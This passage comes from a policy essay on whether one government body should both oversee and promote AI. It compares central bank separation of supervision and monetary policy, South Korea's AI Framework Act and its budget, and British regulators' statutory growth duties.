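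The Bank now has three statutory committees. The Monetary Policy Committee sets interest rates, the Financial Policy Committee looks for risks to the financial system as a whole, and the Prudential Regulation Committee oversees the supervision of banks and insurers. Each has its own legal objectives and some members from outside the Bank.

The Bank of England separates supervision from monetary policy more strictly than the ECB in one respect, since its rate-setting committee cannot object to a supervisory decision. But its committees share more members. The governor chairs all three, and some deputy governors sit on more than one, whereas the chair of the ECB's Supervisory Board may not join the body that sets rates. The 2017 change shows that a supervisor can lose its status as a separate company and keep a decision-making committee with its own duties. It doesn't show whether that committee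 decides differently than a separate agency would.

### Evidence on whether walls work

The most informative test comes from Ioannidou (2003), *Does Monetary Policy Affect the Central Bank's Role in Bank Supervision?*, a working paper published in a journal in 2005. Three federal agencies supervise American banks, and only the Federal Reserve also sets interest rates, so the other two provide a comparison. Ioannidou collected data on all insured commercial and savings banks from 1990 to 1998 and on 1,013 formal actions, which are legally enforceable orders or agreements that require a troubled bank to fix its problems. Ioannidou then used a statistical model to estimate how likely a bank was to face such an action, given its capital, bad loans, size and the economic conditions around it.

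When the Federal Reserve's main interest rate rose by one percentage point from its average of 5.56 per cent, the chance that the Federal Reserve would take formal action against a bank fell by about 22 per cent. Interest rates had no detectable effect on the other two agencies' actions. Ioannidou checked whether the rate was a stand-in for the state of the economy, but growth and unemployment affected all three agencies in much the same way. The Federal Reserve may have gone easier on banks to offset the pressure that higher rates put on them.

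The study covers one country in one decade, and 86 per cent of the actions date from a banking crisis in the first four years. The result held for all but one of the alternative measures of monetary policy. Ioannidou also says that finding such an effect doesn't settle whether to separate the functions. Still, the study is good evidence that one task can influence the other without anybody giving an order. Supervision gave way, as Biber's argument would predict, because its successes are harder to see than low inflation.

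But the Federal Reserve of the 1990s had nothing like the European rules, and the same Board of Governors was responsible for both tasks. Ioannidou's result therefore shows what can happen without strong separation, and supporters of functional separation can cite it in their favor. A similar test of the ECB would be difficult because it directly supervises nearly all the largest euro-area banks and leaves smaller ones to national authorities, so there is no similar group of banks to compare them with.

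Influence may also run the other way, from bank supervision to monetary policy. *The effect of banking supervision on central bank preferences* (Chortareas, Logothetis and colleagues, 2016) used data on many central banks over time and found that those that also supervise banks put less weight on fighting inflation. *The architecture of supervision* (2019), a working paper in the ECB's own series, found that combining the two tasks was not associated with more price or financial instability. Both findings could be right if having both tasks changes a central bank's preferences too little to show in price or financial stability.

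Goodhart and Schoenmaker (1995) studied 104 bank failures in *Should the Functions of Monetary Policy and Banking Supervision Be Separated?* and found fewer failures, on average, in countries where central banks supervised banks. Their 1993 paper covered 90 failures in 22 countries. In that sample, governments contributed money in 3 of the 31 cases where the central bank also supervised banks (10 per cent) and in 17 of the other 59 (29 per cent). The authorities liquidated about a third of the failing banks under either arrangement.

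These comparisons are much weaker evidence than Ioannidou's. Goodhart and Schoenmaker warned in 1993 that their sample was small and not random, and banking systems differ in ways that affect both who supervises and who pays. Fewer failures may not be a good sign, since a supervisor can avoid a failure by rescuing a bank that ought to close. They also thought that the growing use of taxpayers' money for rescues strengthened the case for a separate government agency, because whoever pays will want control.

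Researchers have also studied what central banks gain from combining monetary policy with bank supervision. Ioannidou describes a 1999 study by Peek, Rosengren and Tootell that found that confidential ratings of banks' health helped to predict inflation and unemployment. When Feldman and colleagues repeated the exercise in 2003 with a stricter test, the ratings did not improve inflation forecasts, and they improved unemployment forecasts by at most 0.17 percentage points. Using them would have brought interest rates only 0.04 to 0.12 percentage points closer to the ideal level. A central bank could also ask a separate supervisor for the ratings, although it might not understand how the supervisor arrived at them.

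The gains from sharing could be larger in AI than in central banking because few people can test advanced models. A central bank can usually hire another economist, but an AI office may have only a few people who can judge whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon.

In 2016 the European Court of Auditors reported that the ECB applied the principle of separation between monetary policy and bank supervision but had left gaps in the services both sides share. The Executive Board alone controlled recruitment, promotion and dismissal, even though supervisory staff were supposed to answer to the Supervisory Board's chair for their work. The same communications and computing teams served both sides without separate divisions. The ECB had not analysed the conflicts of interest this might cause, and it did not monitor whether each department kept the functions apart.

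The auditors asked about 16 supervisory decisions and received tables of steps and dates, but not the underlying documents. They also noted that nobody had yet used the mediation panel. That could mean that conflicts are rare, that officials settle them informally beforehand, or that supervisors avoid proposing anything the Governing Council would dislike. The audit is ten years old and the ECB may have closed some of the gaps, but it shows how hard it is for outsiders to verify separation within an institution. Nika (2020) argues on legal grounds in *The ECB's Independence and the Principle of Separation* that the current framework puts the bank's overall independence at risk.

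### Hearing officers, investigators and review boards

A body can also divide the work on a single case among different officials. The European Commission's competition staff investigate a company, set out the charges and draft the final decision, which has led to complaints that they act as both prosecutor and judge. Since 1982 the Commission has used hearing officers to reduce this overlap. They work outside the competition department, settle disputes over access to the file, run the oral hearing and report on whether the company could defend itself properly. The commissioners receive that report before they decide the case.

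A stricter method separates the people who investigate a case from those who decide it. The US Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 generally bars staff who investigated or prosecuted a case from advising on the decision, though the bar does not cover the agency's heads. The ECB passes suspected breaches to an internal investigating unit, whose officers must not have supervised the bank in the previous two years. An AI office could similarly bar a team that has spent months working with a developer from judging whether that developer broke the rules.

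Review boards examine decisions after officials have made them. The ECB's Administrative Board of Review has five members from outside the bank's staff, and its opinions do not bind the ECB. It finalised 44 opinions between 2014 and 2025. It proposed keeping the decision essentially unchanged in 24, proposed amendments or better reasoning in 10, recommended withdrawing the decision in only 2, and found the request inadmissible in 8.

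This board can correct decisions that are too harsh but not ones that are too lenient. Only someone directly affected by a decision may ask for a review, so a member of the public cannot complain that the ECB failed to penalise a bank. Hearing officers also mainly protect the company under investigation. If promotion influences an AI office, the office will probably let a model through or never open a case, and the developer will not appeal against that. An AI office would therefore need outsiders who could challenge a failure to act. The AI Act partly provides for this by letting a panel of independent scientists alert the AI Office to dangerous models.

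The Commission's Regulatory Scrutiny Board, set up in 2015, combines Commission officials with outside experts and checks the analysis behind major rule-making proposals. A department normally needs the board's approval of its impact assessment before a proposal can go to the commissioners, although the commissioners can proceed without it for political reasons. Such a board could question the evidence for a plan to relax AI testing rules. It would not see individual enforcement decisions, and a department can avoid its scrutiny if the Commission agrees to skip the impact assessment.

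### An AI office with both tasks

Suppose a government has an AI office of 200 people that tests models, enforces safety rules and gives developers cheap computing power. Its testers find that a new domestic model helps users attack electricity grids. Colleagues in the same office have just promised the developer a large grant of computing time, and the minister plans to announce it next week. If the office copied the central banks and filled the gaps in their arrangements, it would need rules like these:

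| Rule | Central bank precedent | Effect in this case |
|---|---|---|
| Safety is the only permitted ground for an oversight decision | Article 25 limits ECB supervision to supervisory objectives | The grant cannot count as a reason to release the model |
| A separate board decides, and its chair has a fixed term | The ECB's Supervisory Board and the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Committee | The official who arranged the grant has no vote |
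| The board's decision stands unless the office's head objects in writing by a deadline | The ECB's non-objection procedure, though the AI office should also publish objections | The head cannot quietly leave the file in a drawer |
| The board's chair controls oversight staff's pay and promotion | None at the ECB when the auditors visited | A tester who delays the launch does not lose a promotion for it |
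| Officials share confidential information only when they need it | The ECB's 2014 decision | Grant officials do not see early results and cannot lobby the testers |
| Oversight has its own budget and reserved computing power | The ECB must show supervisory spending separately in its budget | Testing does not have to wait behind subsidised projects |
| Outside experts can demand reasons for inaction, and auditors can see the files | None: the ECB's review board hears complaints only from those a decision affects, and it refused auditors some documents | Someone outside the office can find out why it released the model |

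The office would also need rules for people who move between the two sides. Without them, a tester hoping for a job on the investment team might avoid upsetting it. The ECB manages a similar risk when staff consider offers from private firms. In 2025 it temporarily barred one departing employee from a new job, and in six other cases it took steps such as reassigning tasks or cutting access to files.

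These rules would remove much of the saving that justified keeping one office. If an engineer who tests a developer's model may not also advise on that developer's grant, the two sides cannot fully share that engineer. They could still share computers, testing software, training and general research. The ECB could staff separate teams because it had approved 1,073 supervisory posts for 2015. An office of 200 might have three people who understand attacks on electricity grids, and putting two of them on one side would leave the other with only one.

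An AI office would also lack its own income, which helps keep functions separate at a central bank. Banks paid the ECB €690 million in supervisory fees in 2025, according to accounts reproduced by Disruption Banking, and by law the fees must cover the cost of supervision without exceeding it. An AI office that depends on a ministry's budget can lose its testers in the next spending round. A levy that developers could not negotiate would reduce that risk.

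The ECB's independence also rests on the EU treaties, which member states can change only if all of them agree. A government can usually reorganise an office by administrative order, so a minister could quickly remove the separation between its oversight and promotion functions unless a statute protected it.

Measurable targets are harder to set for AI safety. The ECB's statute puts price stability above its other economic aims, and the bank defines price stability as 2 per cent inflation over the medium term. If concern for weak banks kept interest rates too low for long, the inflation figures would probably show it. An AI office has no such figure for safety, so, as Biber's argument implies, the numbers it does have would favour promotion over oversight.

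A deeper weakness in the comparison with central banks is that both of the ECB's tasks are protected from politicians. In an AI office, promotion is the minister's own programme, and the minister is in charge of both promotion and oversight. Goodhart and Schoenmaker wrote in 1993, when the British government still set interest rates, that conflicts between monetary and supervisory goals in Britain were an order of magnitude less important than conflicts between monetary goals and politics. If the same is true of AI, separating staff within the office addresses the smaller part of the problem.

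They would still reduce the gradual drift towards visible results that Biber describes, which can happen without a minister causing it. But to resist a minister, the oversight board would also need secure funding, a statute and a chair whom the minister could not easily replace. A government that granted all this would already have created most of a separate regulator, and would be keeping it in the same office mainly to share computers, lawyers and a few engineers.

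## The case for keeping oversight and promotion together

Defenders of the joint model object to separating safety staff from promotion staff within an AI office, because it stops the people who write safety rules from using what their colleagues learn by working with industry. They would give one ministry both tasks, let the same people work on both, and have an elected minister settle any conflict.

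Different advocates make different parts of the case. The European Commission and British ministers argue that people take up AI faster when they trust it, which would make good oversight a form of promotion. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank that favours policies to speed up innovation, argues in *One Law Sets South Korea’s AI Policy* for one national strategy and for leaving the rules to ministries that know their sectors. The British MPs on the business committee want elected politicians to decide how much risk is acceptable.

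### Scarce specialists and workable rules

A team that tests advanced AI has a minimum useful size. South Korea's AI Safety Institute opened in November 2024 with eight people on loan from a state laboratory and planned to reach about 30, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Kim Myung-joo, Inaugural Director, "Active International Cooperation"*. Suppose it takes ten people to test whether a model helps with cyberattacks, ten more to test whether it helps with weapons, and another ten to test whether it can escape control. A staff of 30 could cover all three risks. If the government moved half of them to a promotion agency to advise on which models deserve funding, each body would have enough people to cover only one.

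In its response to the *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), the UK government agreed that existing regulators needed money to build their AI capabilities, in some cases urgently. A new safety regulator would compete with all of them for the same scarce recruits.

The shortage of experts justifies only limited sharing of staff, because most promotion does not need anyone who can test an advanced model. Choosing a site for a data centre takes planners and power engineers, and checking a grant takes accountants. Oversight and promotion need the same experts mainly when a government decides which models or research to fund, and a separate regulator could lend testers for that. It would take evidence to establish whether a body further from ministers would struggle to hire testers or get access to models.

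Supporters argue that combining the roles makes rules more workable, because officials learn where a rule fails by helping firms follow it. Lucilla Sioli, who directs the EU AI Office, described such a process at a 2026 conference in Dublin. The office runs a service desk for companies and can address recurring problems in later guidance, according to Bracy in *EU AI sovereignty top of mind during AIGG EU's opening keynote session*. ITIF, like British ministers, prefers to leave rules to bodies that know their sectors, and warns that a central regulator would write rules too rigid for safe products and too weak for dangerous ones.

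But a regulator can know a sector well without having a duty to promote AI in it. A medicines regulator, for example, knows hospitals well but doesn't have to increase the sale of AI to them. Staff at a help desk for companies also hear mostly about the cost of rules, and someone wrongly refused a loan by an automated system is unlikely to call them.

### South Korea's AI Framework Act

South Korea was the first country to put AI strategy, promotion and regulation into a single law. The National Assembly passed the AI Framework Act, also known as the AI Basic Act, on 26 December 2024, during the crisis that followed the president's declaration of martial law. According to Choi's *Analyzing South Korea's Framework Act on the Development of AI*, the act merged 19 bills and had overwhelming support from both main parties. It took effect on 22 January 2026.

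Article 1 of South Korea's AI law lists human rights, quality of life and national competitiveness as purposes, according to CSET's English translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025). The Ministry of Science and ICT carries out most of the law. It writes the national AI plan every three years, runs a platform for training data and recruits foreign experts. The government as a whole must support data centres and regional clusters of AI firms. The same ministry receives developers' safety reports, decides on request whether a system counts as high-impact, inspects firms and orders them to correct violations. Article 20 requires the government to improve regulation to support the AI industry.

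The National AI Strategy Committee, as it is now called, sits above the ministry and is chaired by the president. It approves the plan, and when it recommends changing a law or rule, the relevant ministry must draw up a plan to do so.

The main duties fall on four groups:

| Who | What they must do |
|---|---|
| Providers of generative or high-impact AI | Tell users in advance that they are dealing with AI. Generated content also needs a label, and a clearer one if people could mistake it for reality |
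| Providers of the largest systems, trained with more than 10^26 computing operations | Identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, and report the results to the ministry |
| Providers of high-impact AI | Plan for risks, protect users, explain results where feasible, keep a human in charge and keep records |
| Large foreign firms with no office in the country | Appoint a domestic representative |

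High-impact AI means systems that could significantly affect life, safety or basic rights in ten listed areas, such as energy, medical devices, hiring and lending. The government can add other areas by decree.

The penalties are small. A firm risks an administrative fine of up to 30 million won (about $20,400) if it fails to tell users about the AI, fails to appoint a representative or ignores a corrective order. A developer with a poor safety plan can therefore be fined only after it disobeys an order to improve the plan. For a foreign firm with annual revenue of 1 trillion won, one of the thresholds for needing a representative, the maximum fine is 0.003 per cent of revenue. The law's only prison sentence, of up to three years, is for people who leak a company's confidential information they obtained while working under the act.

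Combining oversight and promotion in one law may have helped safety in South Korea. The country was the first to set formal safety requirements for the most capable systems, according to *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026). Because the law also promoted the AI industry, legislators who cared mainly about industry had a reason to vote for it, including its safety duties. Nobody knows whether a bill with only those duties would have passed, but comparable bills in the British Parliament and the US Congress have not become law.

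### The safety institute

The institute that tests models is part of the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI). ETRI lent the testing institute its first staff and also has a division for commercialising technology. The science ministry announced the appointment of Kim Myung-joo as the testing institute's first director, for a three-year term ending in November 2027 (The Asia Business Daily's *Professor Kim Myung-joo of Seoul Women's University Appointed as the First Director*). The fixed term gives Kim some protection, but the testing institute cannot punish anyone.

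Kim has said that the institute is not a regulatory agency and will make sure that safety rules do not obstruct companies' expansion abroad. The Asia Business Daily's *Global Solidarity and Public-Private Cooperation Hub* reports that Kim also promised at the opening to help Korean firms reduce risks that hurt their competitiveness. These aims need not weaken the tests. A Korean developer that wants to sell in Europe must meet the EU's rules, so it benefits from an honest warning before launch. After a visit, 정 (2026) reported in *AI도 '스트레스 테스트' 한다* that by October 2026 the institute was testing Korean and foreign models for risks to cybersecurity and national security and for risks from agents that act on their own.

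A bad result for an important domestic model would be a harder case, and outsiders might never hear of it. Kim said in January 2025 that the institute would not disclose its evaluation results, according to The Asia Business Daily's *AI Safety Research Director*.

### Enforcement in 2026

The ministry is generally deferring investigations and fines for at least a year from January 2026, except where AI causes serious harm such as deaths or human rights violations, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. Chambers' *Doing Business In* (2026), a legal guide, says the ministry's stated priority is to boost industrial growth rather than punish companies. Observers therefore cannot judge from the first year whether the ministry would act against a Korean developer that it had also funded.

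In the meantime, firms can ask a help desk that the ministry runs through a software industry association. By late September it had received 461 online queries, including 212 about transparency and 117 about whether a system was high-impact (조 (2026), in *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전*). One complaint was that firms that choose an invisible watermark must still tell users in words or speech that AI made the content, so the invisible option saves them little. A law professor at Hanyang University wanted binding legislation, rather than ministry notices, to define a "significant" impact. The ministry has begun revising its guidelines and aims to finish in January 2027, or by mid-2027 at the latest, according to 서울신문's *“AI 늦출 여유 없다”…정부, 고영향 AI 기준 내년 상반기 구체화* (2026).

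This is mixed evidence for the argument about workable rules. The ministry is learning from firms, as defenders of the joint model would expect. But its closeness to industry did not produce clear rules by the time the law took effect, even though that was 13 months after the law passed. The Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* describes the government's preparations in 2025 as insufficient.

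In South Korea, promotion has moved faster than oversight. Since July 2026, public bodies have had to consider AI products first when they buy (이데일리, *AI기본법 시행 반년…‘세계 두 번째’ 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는*, 2026). An October amendment required state-funded projects to share the training data they build (이, *과기부, AI기본법 개정안 통과…데이터 연계·개방 의무화*, 2026). But the ethics principles the government announced in August have no legal force (Lee, *Korea's AI ethics principles lack binding force, specificity*, 2026).

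The budget is the best evidence that promotion is crowding out oversight. The science ministry's plan for 2027 includes 6.149 trillion won for AI performance and infrastructure and 27.4 billion won for safety and trust, a ratio of 224 to 1 (박, 2026, *AI 침해·해킹 지속되는데…안전 예산, 성능·인프라와 224배 격차*). In 2024 the ratio was 36 to 1. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the neglect, because processors cost far more than testers. A single project to buy servers accounts for 3.85 trillion won. Safety spending is also due to rise by 36 per cent, but spending on performance and infrastructure is due to rise by 116 per cent. We would expect such a gap from Biber's argument.

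### Critics on both sides

Some critics think the ministry's interest in growth has left the law with little force. Writing about the draft decree of September 2025 in *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*, the privacy lawyer Min said that the priority given to industry made the regulatory functions "largely symbolic". The ministry had declined to add to the list of high-impact uses and had set its computing threshold ten times higher than the European one. In its own documents, it likened the pause in fines to a regulatory moratorium. Min expected meaningful oversight to come instead from the country's privacy law, because that law has its own strong enforcement agency.

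Business groups want the law to require less. Start-ups have warned about the burden of compliance, according to Ynetnews' *South Korea launches landmark laws to regulate AI*. In October 2026, a large business federation requested 19 changes and objected that AI used only within a company faces the same rules as a service for customers (박 2026, *사내용 AI까지 규제?*).

ITIF praises the decision to unite strategy, promotion and regulation, because a flaw in any of them weakens the others, and it supports central control of the national plan and of spending. But it warns that mistakes do more damage in a single law, and it thinks the regulatory part contains many. It would scrap compulsory labels, which are easy to remove, and the computing threshold, which measures the resources that went into a model instead of the harm it may do. In place of the threshold, it wants the safety institute to test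 systems already in use, track failures and publish its findings. It would also replace the risk plans and records required for high-impact AI with measurable results, set by each sector ministry, that AI systems in its field must achieve.

ITIF also objects that the committee's power over other ministries' rules makes it a "master regulator", and would take that power away. But the committee's vice-chair, Ha Jung-woo, said in November 2026 that it would set a direction for all ministries to follow when they write AI laws, so that firms could predict the rules and the public could feel safe (조 (2026), in *하정우 부위원장 “AI기본법 중심으로 부처별 입법 일관성 강화”*). ITIF therefore supports the joint model less than its praise suggests, because it wants the body that sets the national strategy to stop directing regulation. However, the sector ministries it prefers often promote their own industries too.

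Both sets of critics may be right. Vague duties can burden a start-up that tries to obey them, while a large developer has little to fear from a small fine that the ministry has postponed.

### Whether trust produces adoption

The joint model would be much easier to defend if safety and growth rarely conflicted. Officials have asserted, but not shown, that regulation helps adoption by building trust. Sioli told the Dublin conference that the AI Act was "very much about enabling adoption because people need to trust the technology". The UK government wrote in 2025 that the right regulation would "drive AI trust and adoption across the economy", and the Korean ministry describes its law in similar terms.

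Credible safety testing can help the AI industry sell its products. A hospital that buys software to read scans usually cannot inspect the model inside. If it cannot tell good products from bad ones, it will pay less for either or wait, and makers of good products will lose sales. A credible test lets the hospital tell them apart. Testing also benefits the whole industry, because an accident with one firm's product can put buyers off the others. A ministry responsible for the industry therefore has more reason to care about testing than any single developer does.

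The size of the effect is unclear. Michael McNamara, a member of the European Parliament who worked on amending the AI Act, told the same conference that Europe's problems were computing power, capital and energy, not regulation. If he is right, more trust would do little for European developers, though it might still persuade hospitals and banks to use AI built elsewhere. A useful study would compare how quickly similar buyers adopted products with and without an independent safety check.

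Even a large effect would not cover every case, because adoption depends on how safe people think a product is. ITIF objects that AI labels can create a false sense of security, but a ministry that only wanted adoption would have no reason to mind. Customers also don't see all the harm. A model that helps criminals empty strangers' bank accounts may work perfectly for its paying customers, who would have no reason to stop using it.

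The argument is also weak when a safety measure delays a launch. Suppose testers want three more months with a new agent. The developer immediately loses a quarter's sales and may permanently lose some customers to a foreign rival, while the gain in trust is spread over many firms and years. Such delays might still be good for the industry on average, but the minister would have to give up an announcement this spring for a benefit that may not come until a successor is in office.

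The problem is worse when the state backs the firm. In 2025 the UK government promised to support national champions with computing power, data and help in recruiting, while the same department was responsible for the safety institute. If one of these champions sells an unsafe model, publishing the test result damages trust in both the firm and the minister who chose it, so the quickest way to protect that trust is to withhold the result.

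Defenders of a combined ministry can answer that a cover-up, once exposed, would destroy far more trust than an honest warning. That is true, but it deters the ministry only if exposure is likely. Testers sometimes need secrecy, for example to avoid publishing a method of attack, but when they publish nothing, outsiders cannot tell whether the secrecy is justified. This argument therefore holds only if somebody outside the ministry can see the results.

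### Who should answer for the trade-off

Defenders of ministerial control can also argue that voters should be able to remove whoever decides how much risk they bear. This objection to independent regulators would hold even if safety and growth always conflicted. An overcautious regulator also does harm, for instance by keeping a good diagnostic tool from patients for a year, and the patients cannot vote the regulator out. A minister responsible for both safety and promotion has to answer for accidents and for lost investment. Dividing these tasks makes it harder to know whom to blame. After a lost investment, the minister can point to the regulator, and the regulator can reply that Parliament told it to consider only safety.

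Britain has moved towards this kind of political ownership. Narayan (2026), the AI minister, said in the October speech *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* that the prime minister had given the post a seat at the cabinet table because Britain took AI seriously. Narayan called public safety a non-negotiable priority and also wanted AI to make British businesses more productive. The speech cited the factory inspectorate of 1833 as a precedent. It began with four inspectors, after earlier child labour laws had achieved little because they were poorly enforced. This precedent supports specialist enforcement at least as well as it supports political ownership.

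Supporters of independence reply that Parliament can set the regulator's mandate, demand an annual report, question the regulator's head in public and change the law if it is dissatisfied. Voters may have more control over an official who applies a published mandate than over a minister who weighs safety against growth in private. Elections are also a crude check, since people vote on taxes, health and many other issues, and few will change their vote over one model's release.

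South Korea shows that a legislature can scrutinise a joint ministry too. The budget figures became public because Lee Ju-hee, a member of the ruling Democratic Party, obtained them from the ministry. Between 22 June and 3 August 2026, members also introduced nine bills to amend the act, according to *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (안, 2026). Some would ease the labelling rules, while another would let the state designate and manage models that threaten national security. Legislators can easily track spending, but they would find it much harder to discover that testers had softened a report.

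The case for parliamentary control of an independent regulator is weaker when the regulator's mandate is vague, and a British regulator's mandate would be vague until Parliament defined acceptable harm. Legislatures also tend to review decisions only after harm has occurred.

A government could meet the objection without a joint ministry by letting independent testers publish their findings and leaving the final decision to a minister, who must give reasons. The political choice would stay with someone voters can remove. The minister would lose only control over the evidence, which accountability to voters does not seem to require.

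## The case for independent regulators that must weigh growth

Parliament can also leave decisions with an independent regulator but require it by law to consider economic growth, so that it takes the economic downsides of caution into account.

Britain is the main example. In an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), its ministers restated their policy that existing regulators should handle most AI systems at the point of use. A growth duty on those regulators therefore applies to much of Britain's AI oversight, though not to AISI, which isn't a regulator.

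### The legal forms

The broadest such duty is the growth duty in section 108 of the Deregulation Act 2015, *Exercise of regulatory functions*, which requires a regulator to "have regard to the desirability of promoting economic growth". The regulator must consider how much growth depends on regulators acting only when needed and keeping their action proportionate. The Department for Business and Trade's *Growth duty* page dates the duty from March 2017. In May 2024 the government extended it to the communications, energy and water regulators (Ofcom, Ofgem and Ofwat). According to the UK government's *Government Response to: Smarter Regulation*, the extension excluded the competition powers they share with the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA).

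In its impact assessment for the growth duty, the UK government explained that some regulators saw their duty to protect people as incompatible with economic considerations. The growth duty made clear that they could take the economy into account, which was part of its purpose.

Financial regulators have a stronger duty. The Financial Services and Markets Act 2023 gave a secondary objective to the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which polices how financial firms behave. They must, as far as reasonably possible, facilitate Britain's international competitiveness and medium- to long-term growth while pursuing their main objectives, such as protecting consumers and keeping banks sound.

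The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 returns to the weaker wording for the data protection regulator, which oversees companies' use of personal data to train and run AI. The regulator's principal objective is to secure an appropriate level of protection for personal data and to promote public trust. It must also have regard to the desirability of promoting innovation and competition where it thinks them relevant, alongside matters such as national security and the needs of children. Unlike an earlier bill, which lapsed before the 2024 election, the Act does not let ministers set strategic priorities for the regulator.

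Ministers often issue steers to other regulators, which are statements of what the government wants a regulator to prioritise. These have mostly been non-binding, so a regulator may lawfully depart from one, although the minister who wrote it may also choose the regulator's next chair.

### One decision under three duties

Suppose a developer wants to sell an AI agent that moves customers' money between bank accounts. The regulator has three options:

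- Allow the launch now. Fraudsters will trick the agent into emptying about 500 customers' accounts a year.
- Require a three-month trial. This cuts the number of victims to 50 and costs the developer £4 million in lost sales.
- Require a one-year trial. This cuts the number to 45 and costs £20 million.

The regulator's main task is to give customers "appropriate" protection, and it has decided that fewer than 100 victims a year would meet that standard.

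| Legal status of growth | What the regulator must do | What it may decide |
|---|---|---|
| A matter to "have regard to" | Consider the lost sales seriously, and be able to show that it did | Either trial. It can still order the longer one if it has good reasons to think that sparing five more victims is worth £16 million |
| A secondary objective | Protect customers first, then choose what is best for growth among the options that do so | The three-month trial, unless it has a good reason to reject it |
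| A primary objective equal to safety | Weigh growth directly against protection | Any of the three, including an immediate launch if it thinks the sales justify 450 more victims |

When a regulator has a duty to consider growth, a court would generally ask whether it had really done so, and would let the regulator decide how much weight growth deserved. A secondary objective to support growth restricts the regulator more, because the regulator must also act on it.

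In this example, the result under a secondary growth objective depends on the threshold of 100 victims. If the regulator had set it at 48, only the one-year trial would pass and the growth objective would change nothing. At 600, an immediate launch would pass and the regulator would favour it on growth grounds. The law often leaves such thresholds open. The FCA must secure an "appropriate degree" of consumer protection, and the data protection regulator must secure an "appropriate level" of data protection. A minister who persuades a regulator to relax its idea of what is appropriate can therefore change the outcome even if the ranking of its objectives stays the same.

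Some politicians would go further and give growth the same weight as a regulator's other aims. The bill described in Parallel Parliament's *Regulators (Growth Objective)* would have refocused the whole system around "a shared mission of economic growth".

### What has changed since the duties began

Most regulators say they act on the growth duty, but nobody knows whether it has increased growth. The National Audit Office surveyed 56 regulators for *Regulating for growth* (2026), and 71 per cent reported specific steps, such as adding growth to their impact assessments. The auditors did not check these answers. The business department had no definitive list of the regulators the duty covers, and when it asked for voluntary reports in 2024, only 18 replied.

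Most of the examples in the auditors' summary do not harm safety. Ofgem said the growth duty contributed to its decision to speed up £28 billion of investment in electricity transmission. The data protection regulator launched an online tool that 6,000 businesses have used to write privacy notices.

Financial regulation offers clearer cases of growth affecting protection. In July 2024 the FCA relaxed the rules for companies listed on the stock exchange, for instance by removing compulsory shareholder votes on some large transactions. It said openly that the new rules allowed greater risk, which it thought the economy needed to grow. In January 2025 the Prudential Regulation Authority postponed new international standards on bank capital by a year, to January 2027. It cited uncertainty about when the United States would adopt the standards, as well as competitiveness and growth. It might have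 waited for the United States anyway, so the delay doesn't prove that the secondary objective was decisive.

In June 2025 the Lords Financial Services Regulation Committee finished an inquiry into the financial regulators' secondary objective and criticised both regulators for a culture of risk aversion. The Treasury has since decided to legislate for shorter deadlines for authorising firms and approving their senior managers, according to the UK government's *Consultation Response Regulatory Environment Reforms*. A deadline constrains a regulator more than a secondary objective does, because anyone can see when the regulator has missed it.

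Other official reviews have also focused on whether regulators do enough for business. A second Lords committee called its report *Time is Money: How Regulators Can Support Growth*, and ministers replied in July 2026 (UK government's *Government Response to the Committee's report on Time is Money* (2026)). In June the Public Accounts Committee warned that the Treasury and the business department lacked a robust plan for cutting the cost of regulation, according to Civil Service World's *Government 'needs clearer plan' to deliver growth through regulatory reform* (2026). Checking whether protection had weakened would require different evidence, such as a regulator's reasons for dropping a safety requirement.

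The National Audit Office found one problem that bears directly on safety. Ministers want regulators to take more risks, but the Treasury and the business department had not asked other departments to say how much risk they would accept. A regulator that relaxes mortgage rules to help more people buy homes, for example, must accept that more of them may lose those homes. When ministers don't say how much risk is acceptable, the regulator has to decide and will probably take the blame if things go wrong.

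### Growth demands on AI regulators

Ministers have asked regulators to promote AI as well as regulate it. In January 2025 the UK government agreed that departments should emphasise safe AI innovation in their guidance to regulators and work with them to speed up AI in priority sectors. It also agreed to ask regulators with significant AI work to report publicly on how they had promoted AI innovation. If regulators count launches but not prevented harm in these reports, this could encourage the neglect of safety that Biber describes.

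The government has since added more ways to monitor regulators. According to the UK government's *Regulation Action Plan Progress Report* (2026), ministers now review the performance of key regulators twice a year and have agreed "Growth Goals" with them. Ofgem is to speed up electricity connections for data centres, and the Environment Agency is to simplify the rules on their back-up power. The Health and Safety Executive, which regulates safety at work, is to publish guidance on how the law applies to AI and robots. A public dashboard lets businesses give the government feedback on regulators (UK government's *Growth placed at the heart of regulators' remit*).

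Many of these goals are about speed or clarity, neither of which has to reduce safety. Clear guidance on robots may well prevent accidents. Other goals come closer to the safety decision. In the UK government's *Regulators' Growth Goals*, ministers ask the aviation regulator for an approach to drones that "maximises the likelihood of approvals". The regulator could do that either by helping applicants meet its requirements or by lowering them.

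The planned Regulating for Growth Bill would strengthen these demands. According to the UK government's *The King's Speech 2026 background briefing notes* (2026), it would make growth a higher priority in leading regulators' decisions, require them to report on it, and give ministers a statutory power to issue steers. The government says regulators would still put their core duties first. Long Finance's *The Regulating For Growth Bill*, by a critic who once drafted proposals for a similar law, says it is unclear whether ministers could use the steers only to explain the growth duty or also to direct regulators on other subjects.

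The bill would also let the government temporarily relax rules so that companies could test new products under supervision in a "sandbox". One such sandbox would be an AI Growth Lab covering many sectors. Its first projects would favour applications that match the government's industrial strategy and its plans for British AI, so the aim of promoting AI would influence which companies have rules relaxed first. A sandbox can also help oversight, because a regulator learns how a product behaves with a few hundred users before millions have it. Its value for oversight would depend largely on whether the regulator could end a trial without a minister's permission.

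The government kept the plan after the prime minister changed in 2026. In September the new chancellor, John Healey, promised that the sandbox powers would be ready to use in 2027, according to the UK government's *Chancellor takes axe to delays holding back growth*.

### How ministers replaced the competition authority's chair

The CMA investigates mergers, monopolies and unfair treatment of consumers. It does not regulate AI safety, but it decides cases independently of ministers and has powers over the largest technology firms. Its experience shows how a government can press for growth without changing the law.

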